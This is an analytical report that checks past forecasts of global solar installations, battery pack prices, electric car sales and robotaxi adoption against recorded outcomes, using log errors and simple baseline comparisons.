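The April figure appears in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The higher IEA figure appears in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026), an article for a Norwegian climate website.

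Counts differ partly because capacity can be measured in direct or alternating current. Panels produce direct current, which equipment at the plant converts to alternating current for the grid. Owners often install more panels than this equipment can handle at full output, so the plant's capacity is smaller when measured in alternating current. S&P Global Energy, a market research firm, put China's 2025 additions at about 287 gigawatts in alternating current, according to TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installations Set For 1st Annual Decline In 2026*. BloombergNEF counted 383 gigawatts.

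Switching between counts of solar capacity can make a forecast look up to 10% better or worse, and more if one count measures it in alternating current. The IEA's count is the natural one to use throughout, because many of the disputed projections are also the IEA's. By that count, the world had about 2,800 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2025.

### Agencies and market researchers were too low

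Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland reviewed the scenarios in every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022 in *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?* (2025). In their data, Pielke found good projections of total energy demand but poor ones of solar power. The three researchers reported the same pattern in a summary for pv magazine, and noted that Auke Hoekstra had found in 2019 that the solar projections were too low.

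The IEA's 2022 net-zero scenario had more solar power than any other scenario they reviewed. In it, solar additions peak at 657 gigawatts a year in 2040 and then decline. The world added 634 gigawatts in 2025, within 4% of that peak and fifteen years earlier.

This is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it seems. In a scenario built backwards from a climate goal, a low figure for solar can mean that the IEA chose to have other sources supply more of the energy. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer attribute the low figure to such choices. The scenario meets much of the demand for liquid fuels with bioenergy and oil, whereas they would use fuels made with solar electricity. It also seems to leave out home batteries and parked electric cars that could store power for the grid. All three researchers favour a system run entirely on renewable energy, and Breyer was criticizing the IEA's solar figures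 as early as 2015. They are right about the size of the gap, but it partly reflects a disagreement about what the energy system should look like.

Market researchers also forecast too low, even though they meant to predict sales. In 2019 Wood Mackenzie, a consulting firm, expected yearly installations to level off at 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* (2021). The world added about 540 gigawatts in 2024. BloombergNEF forecast in 2019 that the world would add between 124 and 157 gigawatts in 2021. By early 2021 it had raised this to between 160 and 209 gigawatts, entirely above its old range.

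The table scores forecasts for single years. The 2024 outcome comes from the IEA. The 2022 outcome, about 244 gigawatts, follows from SolarPower Europe's totals and growth rates in pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026).

| Forecast | Year forecast | Predicted (GW) | Actual (GW) | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood Mackenzie, 2019, top of range | 2024 | 125 | 540 | −1.46 |
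| IEA, May 2021 | 2022 | 162 | 244 | −0.41 |
| BloombergNEF, early 2021, conservative | 2022 | 163 | 244 | −0.40 |
| BloombergNEF, early 2021, optimistic | 2022 | 221 | 244 | −0.10 |

SolarPower Europe's counts run 5 to 10% above the IEA's, so BloombergNEF's optimistic figure may have been almost exactly right. The IEA's forecast was much too low by either organization's count, but it was more accurate than the simplest baseline, which assumes that 2022 would match the 135 gigawatts of 2020. That baseline has a log error of −0.59, which gives the IEA a skill of about 0.3.

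The agency's longer-range forecasts were worse, even though it kept raising them. *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years* (Gabbatiss, 2022) compares three editions of the IEA's forecast for all renewable capacity added from 2022 to 2026. The forecast rose from 1,092 gigawatts in the 2020 edition to 1,496 in the 2021 edition and about 1,920 in the 2022 edition. The IEA called the last increase its largest ever upward revision. The world added about 1,490 gigawatts in 2024 and 2025. If it adds the 733 gigawatts that the IEA expects for 2026, the last three years will exceed the 2022 edition's forecast for all five.

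The IEA attributed its 2022 revision to the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and to new policies in Europe, the United States, China and India. The IEA could not reasonably have predicted the war in 2020, but its 2022 forecast accounted for both the war and the new policies and was still far too low.

Installations depend on politics in a way that costs do not. When the United States extended its solar tax credits by two years at the end of 2020, Wood Mackenzie raised its American forecast for 2021 to 2024 by 17%. A forecaster could not have predicted that extension from a cost curve. But political surprises should make forecasts too high about as often as too low, and for more than a decade nearly all the errors were in one direction.

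### The optimists were too high

According to the subtitle of Seba's *Clean Disruption of Energy and Transportation* (2014), Silicon Valley would make oil, nuclear power, natural gas, coal, electric utilities and conventional cars "obsolete by 2030". "Obsolete" is hard to score because it doesn't name a quantity. In *It's a one-two punch* (2015), a pv magazine interview about the book, Seba said more specifically that the cost curve suggested solar would become the world's main source of energy "well before 2030".

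That will almost certainly not happen. Solar supplied just over 8% of the world's electricity in 2025, and a smaller share of its total energy, since most cars, furnaces and boilers still burn fuel. Solar generation has slightly more than doubled in three years. At that pace, it would reach about 9,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, or roughly a quarter of the electricity the world uses today.

Seba's prediction for the growth of the global solar market from 2013 to 2023 missed, but RethinkX says in its review that China kept "nearly exactly" to the predicted rate. This comparison is generous to Seba, because RethinkX chose the fastest-growing large market after seeing the results. With so many countries to choose from, a forecaster can usually find one that matched. The review also sets out to cover only the predictions that Seba "got right", so we can't use it to work out how often he was right.

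RethinkX doesn't give the rate, but Farmer and Lafond reported that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013. We can test an extension of that rate and compare the result with the flat projections that the IEA favoured. At the end of 2018 the world had about 500 gigawatts of solar capacity and was adding about 100 a year.

| Rule applied from the end of 2018 | Capacity at the end of 2025 (GW) | Log error |
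|---|---|---|
| Capacity grows by 42.5% a year | 6,000 | +0.76 |
| The world adds 100 GW every year | 1,200 | −0.85 |
| Actual | 2,800 | |

Capacity grew by about 28% a year over these seven years. Extending the old growth rate overestimated final capacity by almost as large a factor as assuming constant annual additions underestimated it. People who remember the IEA's flat lines still tend to conclude that the exponential forecasters were right.

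Farmer and Lafond's extrapolation implied that solar would supply about 10% of the world's energy in 2025, which was too high. Production fell below its trend, as they had warned, while costs kept falling at close to their old rate.

Lopez, Keiner and Breyer also made a bold forecast, which can't be settled yet. They expect annual solar additions to reach 1,000 gigawatts between 2025 and 2030, and possibly 3,000 during the 2030s. To reach 1,000 gigawatts in 2030, additions would have to grow by about 16% a year from the level the IEA expects for 2026. That is much slower than the 29% average from 2015 to 2024, but much faster than anything the IEA or BloombergNEF now predicts.

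### Are the flat forecasts right this time?

The IEA is again forecasting level annual additions. It expects the world to install 547 gigawatts in 2026, 14% less than in 2025, and 632 gigawatts in 2030, almost the same as in 2025. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the agency expects a total of 3,600 gigawatts from 2026 to 2031, or about 600 a year. BloombergNEF's forecast is similarly flat, at 556 gigawatts in 2026 and 658 in 2030.

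The IEA's history is a reason to be suspicious of its forecasts. Agreement between forecasters provides little reassurance, because Wood Mackenzie's and BloombergNEF's forecasts were also too low in 2019.

The most important change is that forecasters, after years of being too low, are now revising their figures down instead of up. The IEA's 2025 edition cut its forecast for renewable growth by 5%, with solar accounting for more than 70% of the cut, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). It still forecast solar additions approaching 700 gigawatts in 2030, which the 2026 edition lowered to 632. BloombergNEF forecast 649 gigawatts for 2026 as late as August, then 584 in October and 556 at the end of November. If the latest figure is right, the August forecast was too high, with a log error of +0.15 only a few months before the end of the year.

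The slowdown has also started to appear in the data. According to SolarPower Europe, growth fell from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that China's additions were almost 55% lower in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier. That percentage exaggerates the fall because developers rushed to finish projects in early 2025, before China replaced fixed payments with competitive auctions that June. BloombergNEF expects a 37% fall for the whole of 2026.

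The reason for the slowdown is also easier to observe than the grid limits that Koomey suspected in the IEA's old model. All the solar plants in a region generate most of their power around midday. As more of them connect, they push down the midday price, and grid operators sometimes have to switch plants off to avoid overloading the lines. A new plant then earns less, however little it cost to build. Auctions exposed Chinese developers to this drop in earnings, which fixed payments had protected them from. Joule Post reports that the midday glut has spread from Asia to Brazil and much of Europe. Cost curves leave this effect out because they track only what panels cost.

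Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036 if they kept growing at current rates. Growth must slow before then, but this limit did not require it to stop in 2026.

The main reason to doubt a lasting plateau is that the fall comes from China. BloombergNEF's figures imply that additions outside China will rise 15%, from about 272 gigawatts in 2025 to 313 in 2026, even though American policy has turned against solar. A fall caused by a change in Chinese payment rules could end once developers adjust, perhaps by adding batteries that store midday power for the evening. Additions have also recovered from a fall before. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) reported that GlobalData, a market research firm, expects the first fall in yearly additions since 2018. Additions rose about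 sixfold in the seven years after 2018.

SolarPower Europe also forecasts more growth. It expects additions to fall by 8% in 2026, but total capacity to pass 6,600 gigawatts by 2030, according to TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead* (2026). By SolarPower Europe's count, the world had about 3,000 gigawatts at the start of 2026, so reaching that total would require around 720 gigawatts a year. As an industry association, it has an interest in optimism, but past installations have usually come closer to the optimistic end of the range of forecasts.

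The forecast for 2026 is probably about right, because most of the year's installations have already happened. The forecast of no net growth between 2025 and 2030 is much less certain. Additions in 2028 should show which view is more accurate. The table starts from the IEA's estimate of 547 gigawatts for 2026.

| Growth after 2026 | Additions in 2028 (GW) |
|---|---|
| The IEA's path to 632 GW in 2030 | about 590 |
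| 12% a year, as in 2025 | about 690 |
| 16% a year, enough to reach 1,000 GW in 2030 | about 740 |
| 29% a year, the 2015–2024 average | about 910 |

If the world adds less than about 650 gigawatts of solar in 2028, the IEA will have been right to expect a plateau. If it adds more than 750, the IEA's forecast will have been more than 20% too low within two years, repeating its earlier underestimates. A result in between would fit slower growth without a plateau.

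Low solar additions in 2028 could still have more than one cause. If additions stay low in China but keep growing in India, Africa and Southeast Asia, the main cause will be Chinese policy. If they also stall in countries that kept their policies unchanged but saw midday electricity prices collapse, solar has reached a limit that cheaper panels alone cannot remove.

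## Electric cars and batteries: did falling costs set the pace of sales?

Batteries have fallen in cost faster than any other part of an electric car. Forecasts of battery prices have been mostly accurate, but sales forecasts have been less so. ARK Invest's sales forecasts were two to three times too high, while those of banks and market researchers were usually too low. Falling costs made electric cars competitive, but governments and carmakers strongly influenced when people bought them.

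### Battery packs and the $100 mark

Forecasters have long treated $100 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of storage as roughly the price at which electric cars can compete with petrol cars. The table shows average battery pack prices per kWh from BloombergNEF's yearly surveys. The 2023 and 2024 averages come from Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025), the 2025 prices from BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), and the newest from Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026).

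| Year | All packs | Packs for battery-electric cars | All packs in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $139 | – | – |
| 2024 | $115 | under $100 | – |
| 2025 | $108 | $99 | $84 |
| 2026 | $117 | $104 | $88 |

Each price is in the dollars of its own year. After adjusting for inflation, BloombergNEF puts the 2026 rise at 5%, from $111 to $117.

In 2014 Seba wrote that his projections from 2010 pointed to $100 per kWh by 2028, and that "now it looks like it will happen even sooner", according to RethinkX. He didn't specify which packs or which year's dollars he meant. The average for all packs is still above $100, with two years to go. Packs for battery-electric cars fell below $100 in 2024, four years early. The average for all packs did too if measured in 2014 dollars, because American consumer prices rose by about a third between 2014 and 2024. The prediction has therefore either come true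 already or still has time to, although the target was generous because any date up to 2028 would count.

A more precise forecast did slightly worse. In December 2021 BloombergNEF expected that average battery pack prices could fall below $100 per kilowatt-hour by 2024, according to Energy-Storage.news' *BloombergNEF* (2021). The 2024 average was $115, a log error of −0.14, and the date is already off by more than two years. The average for battery-electric cars alone did fall below $100 by 2024.

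BloombergNEF also missed at short range. In December 2025 it forecast that battery prices would fall 3% to $105 in 2026 (EVXL, *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts*, 2025). The log error was −0.11, compared with −0.08 for a forecast that repeated the 2025 price.

A rough projection from 2010 held up better than a specialist's forecast made one year ahead because a shock can easily outweigh the downward trend in a single year, but most shocks matter less than the trend over a decade. Evelina Stoikou, who leads BloombergNEF's battery research, made a similar point in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*. She said that supply, demand and policy can move prices in the near term but typically don't change their path over five or ten years.

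The shock in 2026 came mainly from Chinese demand for batteries that store power for the grid, not from cars. That demand exceeded expectations and tightened the supply of lithium iron phosphate batteries, the cheapest common type. Prices for grid storage batteries rose 23%, compared with 2% for packs in battery-electric cars. Tariffs and the cost of local production raised North American prices by 16%, while European prices fell 4%.

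### From cheap batteries to cheap cars

A forecaster can be right about battery costs and still be wrong about car prices. In its *Big Ideas 2021* report, ARK Invest used a learning rate of 28% for battery cells to forecast the sticker price of an electric car with a 350-mile range. It predicted that the price would fall from $50,000 in 2019 to $26,000 in 2023, matching a Toyota Camry, and to $18,000 in 2025.

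At about four miles per kWh, such a car needs a battery of nearly 90 kWh. At the 2025 average of $99 per kWh, that battery costs about $8,700, leaving little more than $9,000 for the rest of the car and the carmaker's profit. The body, seats, brakes and wheels do not fall in cost as batteries do.

Prices in the United States stayed far above ARK's forecast. According to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), fewer than one in five electric models sold there in 2025 had a starting price below about $40,000, the median price buyers paid for a petrol or diesel car. In China, about 30% of battery-electric models started below $20,000, although cheaper cars generally have smaller batteries and shorter ranges.

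RethinkX claims much greater accuracy for Seba's forecast of electric car prices. In 2014 he predicted that a car with a 200-mile range would cost $15,616 in 2023. RethinkX's figure for that year is $15,741, a log error of −0.01. To get it, RethinkX took the list price of the cheapest electric car on the market, the Chevrolet Bolt, adjusted it to 2014 dollars and scaled it to a 200-mile range. Under this scaling, a $50,000 car with a 400-mile range would count as a $25,000 one. The result is good evidence that drivers could get more range for their money, but it is not a price that anyone paid for a whole car.

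Carmakers used some of the savings on batteries to build larger cars. In Germany, battery-electric cars would have been roughly 20% cheaper on average in 2025 if buyers and carmakers had not moved towards larger models since 2021. The average German buyer still paid about 20% more for a battery-electric car than for a petrol one, a bigger premium than in 2021, even though average battery pack prices had fallen by 22% in the previous two years.

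### The sales forecasts

The IEA counts about 21 million electric cars sold in 2025, or 25% of all new cars. About 65% of those electric cars, or roughly 13.5 million, were battery-electric. ARK's starting figures match counts of battery-electric cars alone, so the fair comparison for its forecasts is the battery-electric figure.

ARK first forecast that about 17 million electric vehicles would be sold in 2022 (Korus, 2017, *Electric Vehicle Sales Forecasts Are Taking Off*). It then forecast 37 million for 2024, according to The Northern Miner's *EV sales to hit 37 million by 2024, ARK says*. *Big Ideas 2021* forecast 40 million for 2025. In January 2022, ARK forecast 40 million again, but for 2026 (Benzinga, 2022).

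The other forecasts come from several kinds of organization:

- UBS later raised its 2017 forecast for 2025 from 14% of world sales to 20%, according to ETF Trends.
- In September 2021 S&P Global forecast a share of just over 15% in 2025.
- Gartner (2022), a market research firm, forecast 6 million sales in 2022.
- Wood Mackenzie forecast just under 5 million sales in 2021, by its own account in Wood Mackenzie's *How electric cars will move from niche to disruptor*.

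UBS's research goes to clients, so the UBS figures here come from press reports and are less certain than forecasts that others published themselves. In the table, a negative date error means sales reached the predicted level earlier than forecast.

| Forecast | Counts plug-in hybrids? | Predicted | Actual | Log error | Date error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbib and Seba, 2017, US share in 2024 | No | nearly 100% | about 10% | +2.3 | more than +1 |
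| Korus (ARK), 2017, sales in 2022 | No | 17 million | 7.8 million | +0.78 | more than +3 |
| ARK, 2020, sales in 2024 | No | 37 million | 11 million | +1.21 | more than +1 |
| ARK Invest, 2021, sales in 2025 | No | 40 million | 13.5 million | +1.09 | not yet reached |
| ARK, 2022, sales in 2026 | No | 40 million | 15 million (expected) | +0.98 | not yet reached |
| UBS, 2017, share in 2025 | Unclear | 14% | 25% | −0.58 | −3 |
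| UBS, later, share in 2025 | Unclear | 20% | 25% | −0.22 | −1 |
| S&P Global, 2021, share in 2025 | Yes | 15% | 25% | −0.51 | −2 |
| Wood Mackenzie, sales in 2021 | Probably | 5 million | 6.5 million | −0.26 | 0 |
| Gartner, 2022, sales in 2022 | Yes | 6 million | 10 million | −0.51 | −1 |

Arbib and Seba had the largest error. They predicted that Americans would have practically stopped buying new petrol cars by 2024, but only about 10% of new cars that year were electric. That 10% includes plug-in hybrids, so the true error is slightly larger. However, their prediction depended on regulators approving driverless cars around 2021.

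In *The Increase In Electric Vehicles Sales Is Likely To Be Exponential* (September 2022), ARK Invest defended its 2017 forecast of 17 million sales in 2022, saying it was closer to the likely result than the 2 million that various agencies had predicted. By log error this is true, since 2 million gives −1.36. But ARK's *The Future of Autos and Trucks is Electric* (2017) had put the agencies' range at 2 to 4 million, and 4 million gives −0.67, slightly better than ARK's own score. ARK had also derived the worldwide figures itself by extending the EIA's estimates, so they are not quite the agency's own forecast.

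ARK's later forecasts are harder to defend. Battery-electric sales rose 38%, from 1.45 million in 2018 to about 2 million in 2019. Extending that rate for five years would have given 10 million for 2024, within about 10% of the outcome. ARK forecast 37 million, which required growth of 79% a year. Each new edition started from the latest data but was again too high, much as the IEA's solar projections were repeatedly too low. ARK did lower its assumed growth rate, to 53% a year in 2022 and about 33% in 2024.

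Gartner missed for a different reason. Its forecast of 50% growth was close to the actual rate of about 54%, but it started from 4 million sales in 2021, while Wood Mackenzie counted 6.5 million. Part of that gap may come from differences in what the two firms count.

S&P Global also forecast sales by region, which makes it possible to see where the error came from.

| Region | Predicted share, 2025 | Actual share | Log error |
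|---|---|---|---|
| China | 20% | 55% | −1.01 |
| European Union | 37% | 27% | +0.32 |
| United States | 10% | just under 10% | about 0 |

China accounts for almost all of the error in the world figure. If only 20% of Chinese buyers had chosen electric cars, the world share would have been about the 15% that S&P Global predicted. S&P Global attributed the expected rise to government incentives and emissions rules. That may explain why it was too optimistic about Europe, which has strict rules, and too pessimistic about China, where electric cars became cheaper than petrol ones.

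Oil producers' and energy agencies' early forecasts were also too low. Korus reports that OPEC (the group of oil-exporting countries) and the EIA both raised their forecasts of yearly electric car sales more than tenfold within about a year. When two forecasts for the same year differ by a factor of ten, at least one must be wrong by a factor of three or more.

Some longer-range projections can't be scored yet. The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2021* (2021) projected 145 million electric vehicles on the road in 2030 in its stated policies scenario. There were roughly 80 million at the end of 2025, so at current sales the fleet will pass 145 million in 2028 or 2029, a year or two early. That would be a much smaller miss than those in the IEA's solar scenarios. BloombergNEF once expected 495 million zero-emission cars by 2040. The IEA now projects as many as 510 million electric vehicles by 2035,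 although its count includes plug-in hybrids and trucks.

### Exponential or linear?

In September 2022 ARK said it disagreed with other forecasters about whether growth would be exponential or linear. The consensus forecast for 2027 was 20 million electric car sales, which ARK called linear. ARK expected 45 million, or 59 million if robotaxis took off. In January 2023 it raised its forecast to 60 million, according to a podcast page for ARK Invest's *FYI*.

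Sales growth since then has looked linear. The IEA found that yearly sales rose by about 3.5 million in 2025, for the fifth year in a row. Adding the same amount to a growing total lowers the growth rate, which fell from about 54% in 2022 to 20% in 2025.

The table compares two simple rules that someone could have applied at the end of 2022, when sales had just risen from 6.5 to 10 million. The numbers are in millions and include plug-in hybrids.

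| Year | 3.5 million more each year | 54% more each year | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13.5 | 15.4 | about 14 |
| 2024 | 17.0 | 23.7 | 17.5 |
| 2025 | 20.5 | 36.4 | 21 |
| 2026 | 24.0 | 56.0 | 23 (expected) |

For 2025 the straight line has a log error of −0.02, compared with +0.55 for steady percentage growth. But starting from 2019, the straight line gives 4.8 million battery-electric sales in 2024, less than half the real number, while steady percentage growth was almost right. Sales grew exponentially only while the market was small. A forecaster could not have known from either rule when to switch to the other.

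ARK also calls its exponential curves S-curves, which are normally close to straight in the middle. But on an S-curve that ends near 100%, the yearly gain in electric cars' share of sales keeps growing until the share reaches half. Worldwide, the gain stopped growing at a share of about 9%, so the world as a whole is not on a single S-curve unless the curve levels off far below 100%.

The world's steady growth of 3.5 million sales a year is the sum of very different regional and national paths. In China the electric share rose by about ten percentage points a year from 2020 to 2024, then by six in 2025, after passing half of sales, which fits an S-curve. In Türkiye the share rose from just over 1% in 2022 to more than 20% in 2025, while in the United States it barely moved. In 2025 China added almost 2 million sales, Europe 1 million and the United States none. European sales had stagnated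 the year before.

The steady total is a weak basis for forecasting because it is partly a coincidence, and it may already be ending. The IEA's latest forecast is for sales of 23 million in 2026, or 28% of the market, which is only about 2 million more than in 2025. First-quarter sales were 8% lower than a year before, so sales over the rest of the year need to be about 15% higher than in the same months of 2025 to reach 23 million.

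The two views imply very different results for 2030. If annual sales kept rising by 3.5 million a year, they would reach about 38 million, which is just under half the market and close to UBS's forecast of 50%. ARK's forecast of 74 million would be about three-quarters of new car sales, according to Hetzner (2024), in *Cathie Wood’s ARK Invest isn’t falling for the waning hype around EVs*. Reaching that number from 13.5 million would require growth of more than 40% a year. In *Ignore the noise pollution*, Akaash TK of ARK wrote that combustion cars had lost an average of five percentage points of market share a year since 2019. He meant this as evidence of their demise, but a constant loss of five points a year is linear, and at that pace they would not disappear from new sales until about 2040.

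The IEA's scenarios now look cautious. In them, electric cars reach about 50% of car sales in 2035. If the car market stays the same size, that implies annual electric car sales grow by only about 2 million each year.

### Price, policy and the cars on offer

Electric car sales have often not risen fastest when battery packs got cheaper, which suggests that battery costs alone did not set the pace. In 2022 average pack prices rose for the first time, yet worldwide sales grew by more than half. In 2024 pack prices fell by 20% after inflation while European sales stagnated. In 2025 prices fell by only 8%, but European sales rose by more than 30%, mainly because the European Union tightened its emissions limits for new cars.

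China, Norway and the United States show how several causes combine.

| | China | Norway | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric share, 2025 | almost 55% | 97% | just under 10% |
| Price before incentives | Nearly 70% of battery-electric cars cheaper than petrol equivalents | Similar to the rest of Europe | Battery-electric SUVs almost 25% dearer |
| Main policy | Slightly larger trade-in grant for electric cars | No purchase tax on most electric cars | Tax credit until September 2025 |
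| Models | Nearly 700 electric, 60% more than conventional | Similar to the rest of Europe | Electric just under 30% of models, most of them large |

**Norway** shows how much policy can raise electric car sales even when the cars aren't cheap to build. Norwegians choose from much the same range of cars as Germans, and carmakers pay similar prices for the batteries, but 97% of new cars in Norway were electric, compared with 30% in Germany. The main difference is tax. In 2025 Norway exempted battery-electric cars from purchase tax up to a price of about $47,000, so an electric car could be cheaper to buy even when it cost more to build. Norway's result may not be repeated elsewhere, because the country is small and rich, and few governments would want to copy such an expensive tax break in a large car market.

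In **the United States**, sales of electric cars fell when the government withdrew support before they could compete without it. Congress ended the federal tax credit, worth up to $7,500 on a new car, after September 2025. Sales were almost 15% higher than a year earlier in the first nine months of 2025, but 45% lower than a year earlier in the fourth quarter. Battery technology had not changed between September and October, so it cannot explain the drop. Some buyers had brought their purchases forward, which exaggerates the drop, but sales were still lower than a year earlier in the first quarter of 2026.

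Electric car sales also fell in New Zealand, by 70% in 2024, after the government ended its discount for clean cars, and in Canada, by more than 30% in 2025, after a rebate ended. In Germany the price premium for a small battery-electric car fell from around 50% in earlier years to about 20% in 2025. Electric cars still had a lower share of small-car sales than three years before, but Germany had ended its purchase grants in the meantime.

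**China** provides the best evidence for the cost forecasters. Comparing different sizes of car within one country keeps national policy roughly constant:

- Small electric cars are cheap enough to have displaced practically all their petrol rivals.
- Battery-electric SUVs reached the same price as petrol ones in 2025, and electric cars took more than 55% of SUV sales.
- Medium-sized battery-electric cars still cost up to 15% more, and the electric share was just over 40%.

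Electric cars sell better when they are cheaper, as a cost model would predict. But they have a 40% share of sales even where they cost more, so many people also buy them for other reasons, such as lower running costs.

China's price advantage has also begun to replace government support. The trade-in programme paid 20,000 yuan (about $2,750) towards an electric car and 15,000 yuan towards a conventional one, so it favoured electric cars by only about $700. In early 2026 the government reduced its tax exemptions for electric cars and tightened the grants. Sales fell in the first quarter, but in April electric cars took a record share of the market, more than 60%. High petrol prices after the start of the Iran war probably helped, and electric car sales for the year to date were still lower than in 2025. Even so, the contrast with the United States suggests that the main effect of falling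 costs is on whether sales survive when a subsidy ends.

Chinese policy helped create those low costs. Wood Mackenzie described subsidies as a big factor in 2021, when China and Europe accounted for 84% of world sales. If Wright's law reflects real learning, subsidized sales made later batteries cheaper, so cost and policy are not entirely separate causes.

Policy also affects battery prices directly. In 2026 the average North American pack cost $57 more per kWh than the average Chinese one, largely because of tariffs and more expensive local factories. That would add about $3,400 to the price of a 60 kWh car battery. BloombergNEF says higher pack prices are a big part of why electric cars still cost more than petrol ones in North America and Europe.

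The choice of models affects sales separately from price and subsidy. Japan subsidizes electric cars, but they made up less than 3% of sales in 2025. Japanese carmakers have concentrated on ordinary hybrids, and many people live in apartments without a place to charge. In Europe, the emissions limits pushed carmakers to release cheaper electric cars, such as the Renault 5, and the number of electric models rose by almost 35% in a year. New models accounted for about a third of the fall in average electric car prices in Germany and the United Kingdom. A forecaster looking only at battery costs would have missed both the earlier delay and the sudden improvement.

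### The peak in petrol cars

The optimists were right that sales of petrol cars were near their peak. Worldwide sales of petrol and diesel cars peaked in 2017, the year Arbib and Seba published their transport report, and they don't return to that level in any of the IEA's current scenarios. An investor who believed ARK's 2017 forecast would have been too early, but would have had a better idea of the industry's direction than one who expected electric cars to remain a niche.

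Electric cars did not cause the peak in petrol car sales. ARK Invest's own data show sales of petrol cars falling 4% in 2019 and 15% in 2020, when battery-electric cars were still under 3% of the market. The whole car market was shrinking, and then the pandemic hit. Electric cars later took many of the sales that petrol cars would otherwise have regained. In 2025 about 62 million of the world's new cars were not electric.

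New car sales have also not collapsed in the way Arbib and Seba described. They predicted that by 2030 carmakers would make 70% fewer new cars and trucks a year for Americans, which would reduce the 18 million vehicles they expected Americans to buy in 2020 to about 5.4 million. Americans bought roughly 15 million new cars in 2025, so sales would have to fall by almost a fifth every year to reach that level by 2030.

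## Robotaxis: was the obstacle cost, capability or permission?

Robotaxis now carry paying passengers in many cities, but they arrived later than most forecasters expected and still account for a tiny share of American travel. They were late mainly because driving software took years longer than expected to handle rare situations. High costs help explain why robotaxis compete with taxis and not yet with private cars, but they did not stop companies from launching. Regulators slowed some companies, usually after something had gone wrong on the road.

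### What forecasters expected

Arbib and Seba chose 2021 as the start date for robotaxis, which they forecast would provide 95% of US passenger miles by 2030. That start date was close to the industry's own. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none of them has come true.

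In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. He meant cars that Tesla's customers already owned, which would use new software to carry paying passengers when their owners were not using them.

Consulting firms and banks were only slightly more cautious. In 2017 BCG estimated that shared driverless electric cars could account for a quarter of the miles Americans drive by 2030. McKinsey wrote in 2016 that up to 15% of new cars sold in 2030 could be fully autonomous. Goldman Sachs expected the world ride-hailing market to reach $285 billion in 2030. Keeney of ARK Invest later forecast more than $11 trillion, nearly 40 times as much.

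Two well-known forecasters expected slow progress. Todd Litman, a Canadian transport planner, has published and updated his predictions since 2013. Mobility Lab reported his early view in *Fully Driverless Cars Will Be Ready in 2060, Report Finds* (2015). Rodney Brooks, a roboticist with 50 years' experience in AI, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every January since. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year.

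### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, is by far the largest American operator. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that it has about 4,000 cars, operates in 15 cities and provides more than half a million paid rides a week. Counts that treat San José as part of San Francisco give 14 cities. Waymo had aimed for a million rides a week by the end of 2026 and, with a few weeks left, is at little more than half that.

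Waymo's fleet is concentrated in a few places. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) lists more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens each in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Its service areas totaled about 1,600 square miles in September. In October, Waymo announced nearly 250 more within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

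Waymo's growth has been uneven. It stopped using freeways for more than two months before returning at the end of July. Fortune reported that in November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered an area closed for construction, and that Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. Service on city streets was not affected.

Tesla's robotaxi service is much smaller. It started rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the car to supervise. Its cars had driven only 380,000 miles without a supervisor by late July 2026, but more than a million by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). In December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles but didn't say whether they included supervised ones. Its fleet has more than 1,300 cars, according to *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari).

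In China, Baidu and Pony.ai run the best-known services. Baidu reported more than 250,000 rides in one week in October 2025, similar to Waymo's weekly total at the time. Worldwide, driverless taxis operate commercially in more than 20 cities, according to the IEA's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### The share of miles

Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter, the figure in the headline of El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). That is 200 million a year. Arbib and Seba put American travel at 4 trillion passenger miles a year before robotaxis arrive, so:

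share = 200 million ÷ 4 trillion = 0.005%

doublings needed = log₂(95% ÷ 0.005%) = log₂(19,000) ≈ 14

This calculation is generous to Arbib and Seba, because the 200 million includes miles with nobody in the car and because they expected total travel to grow to 6 trillion miles by 2030. Correcting for either would add at most one more doubling. Tesla's miles are too few to change the result.

Fourteen doublings in the four years to the end of 2030 would mean one every three and a half months. The table shows what slower growth would produce.

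| Miles double every | Share of US passenger miles at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| 12 months, roughly Waymo's recent pace in California | 0.08% |
| 6 months, the pace of Waymo's fleet plan | 1.3% |
| 3.4 months | about 95% |

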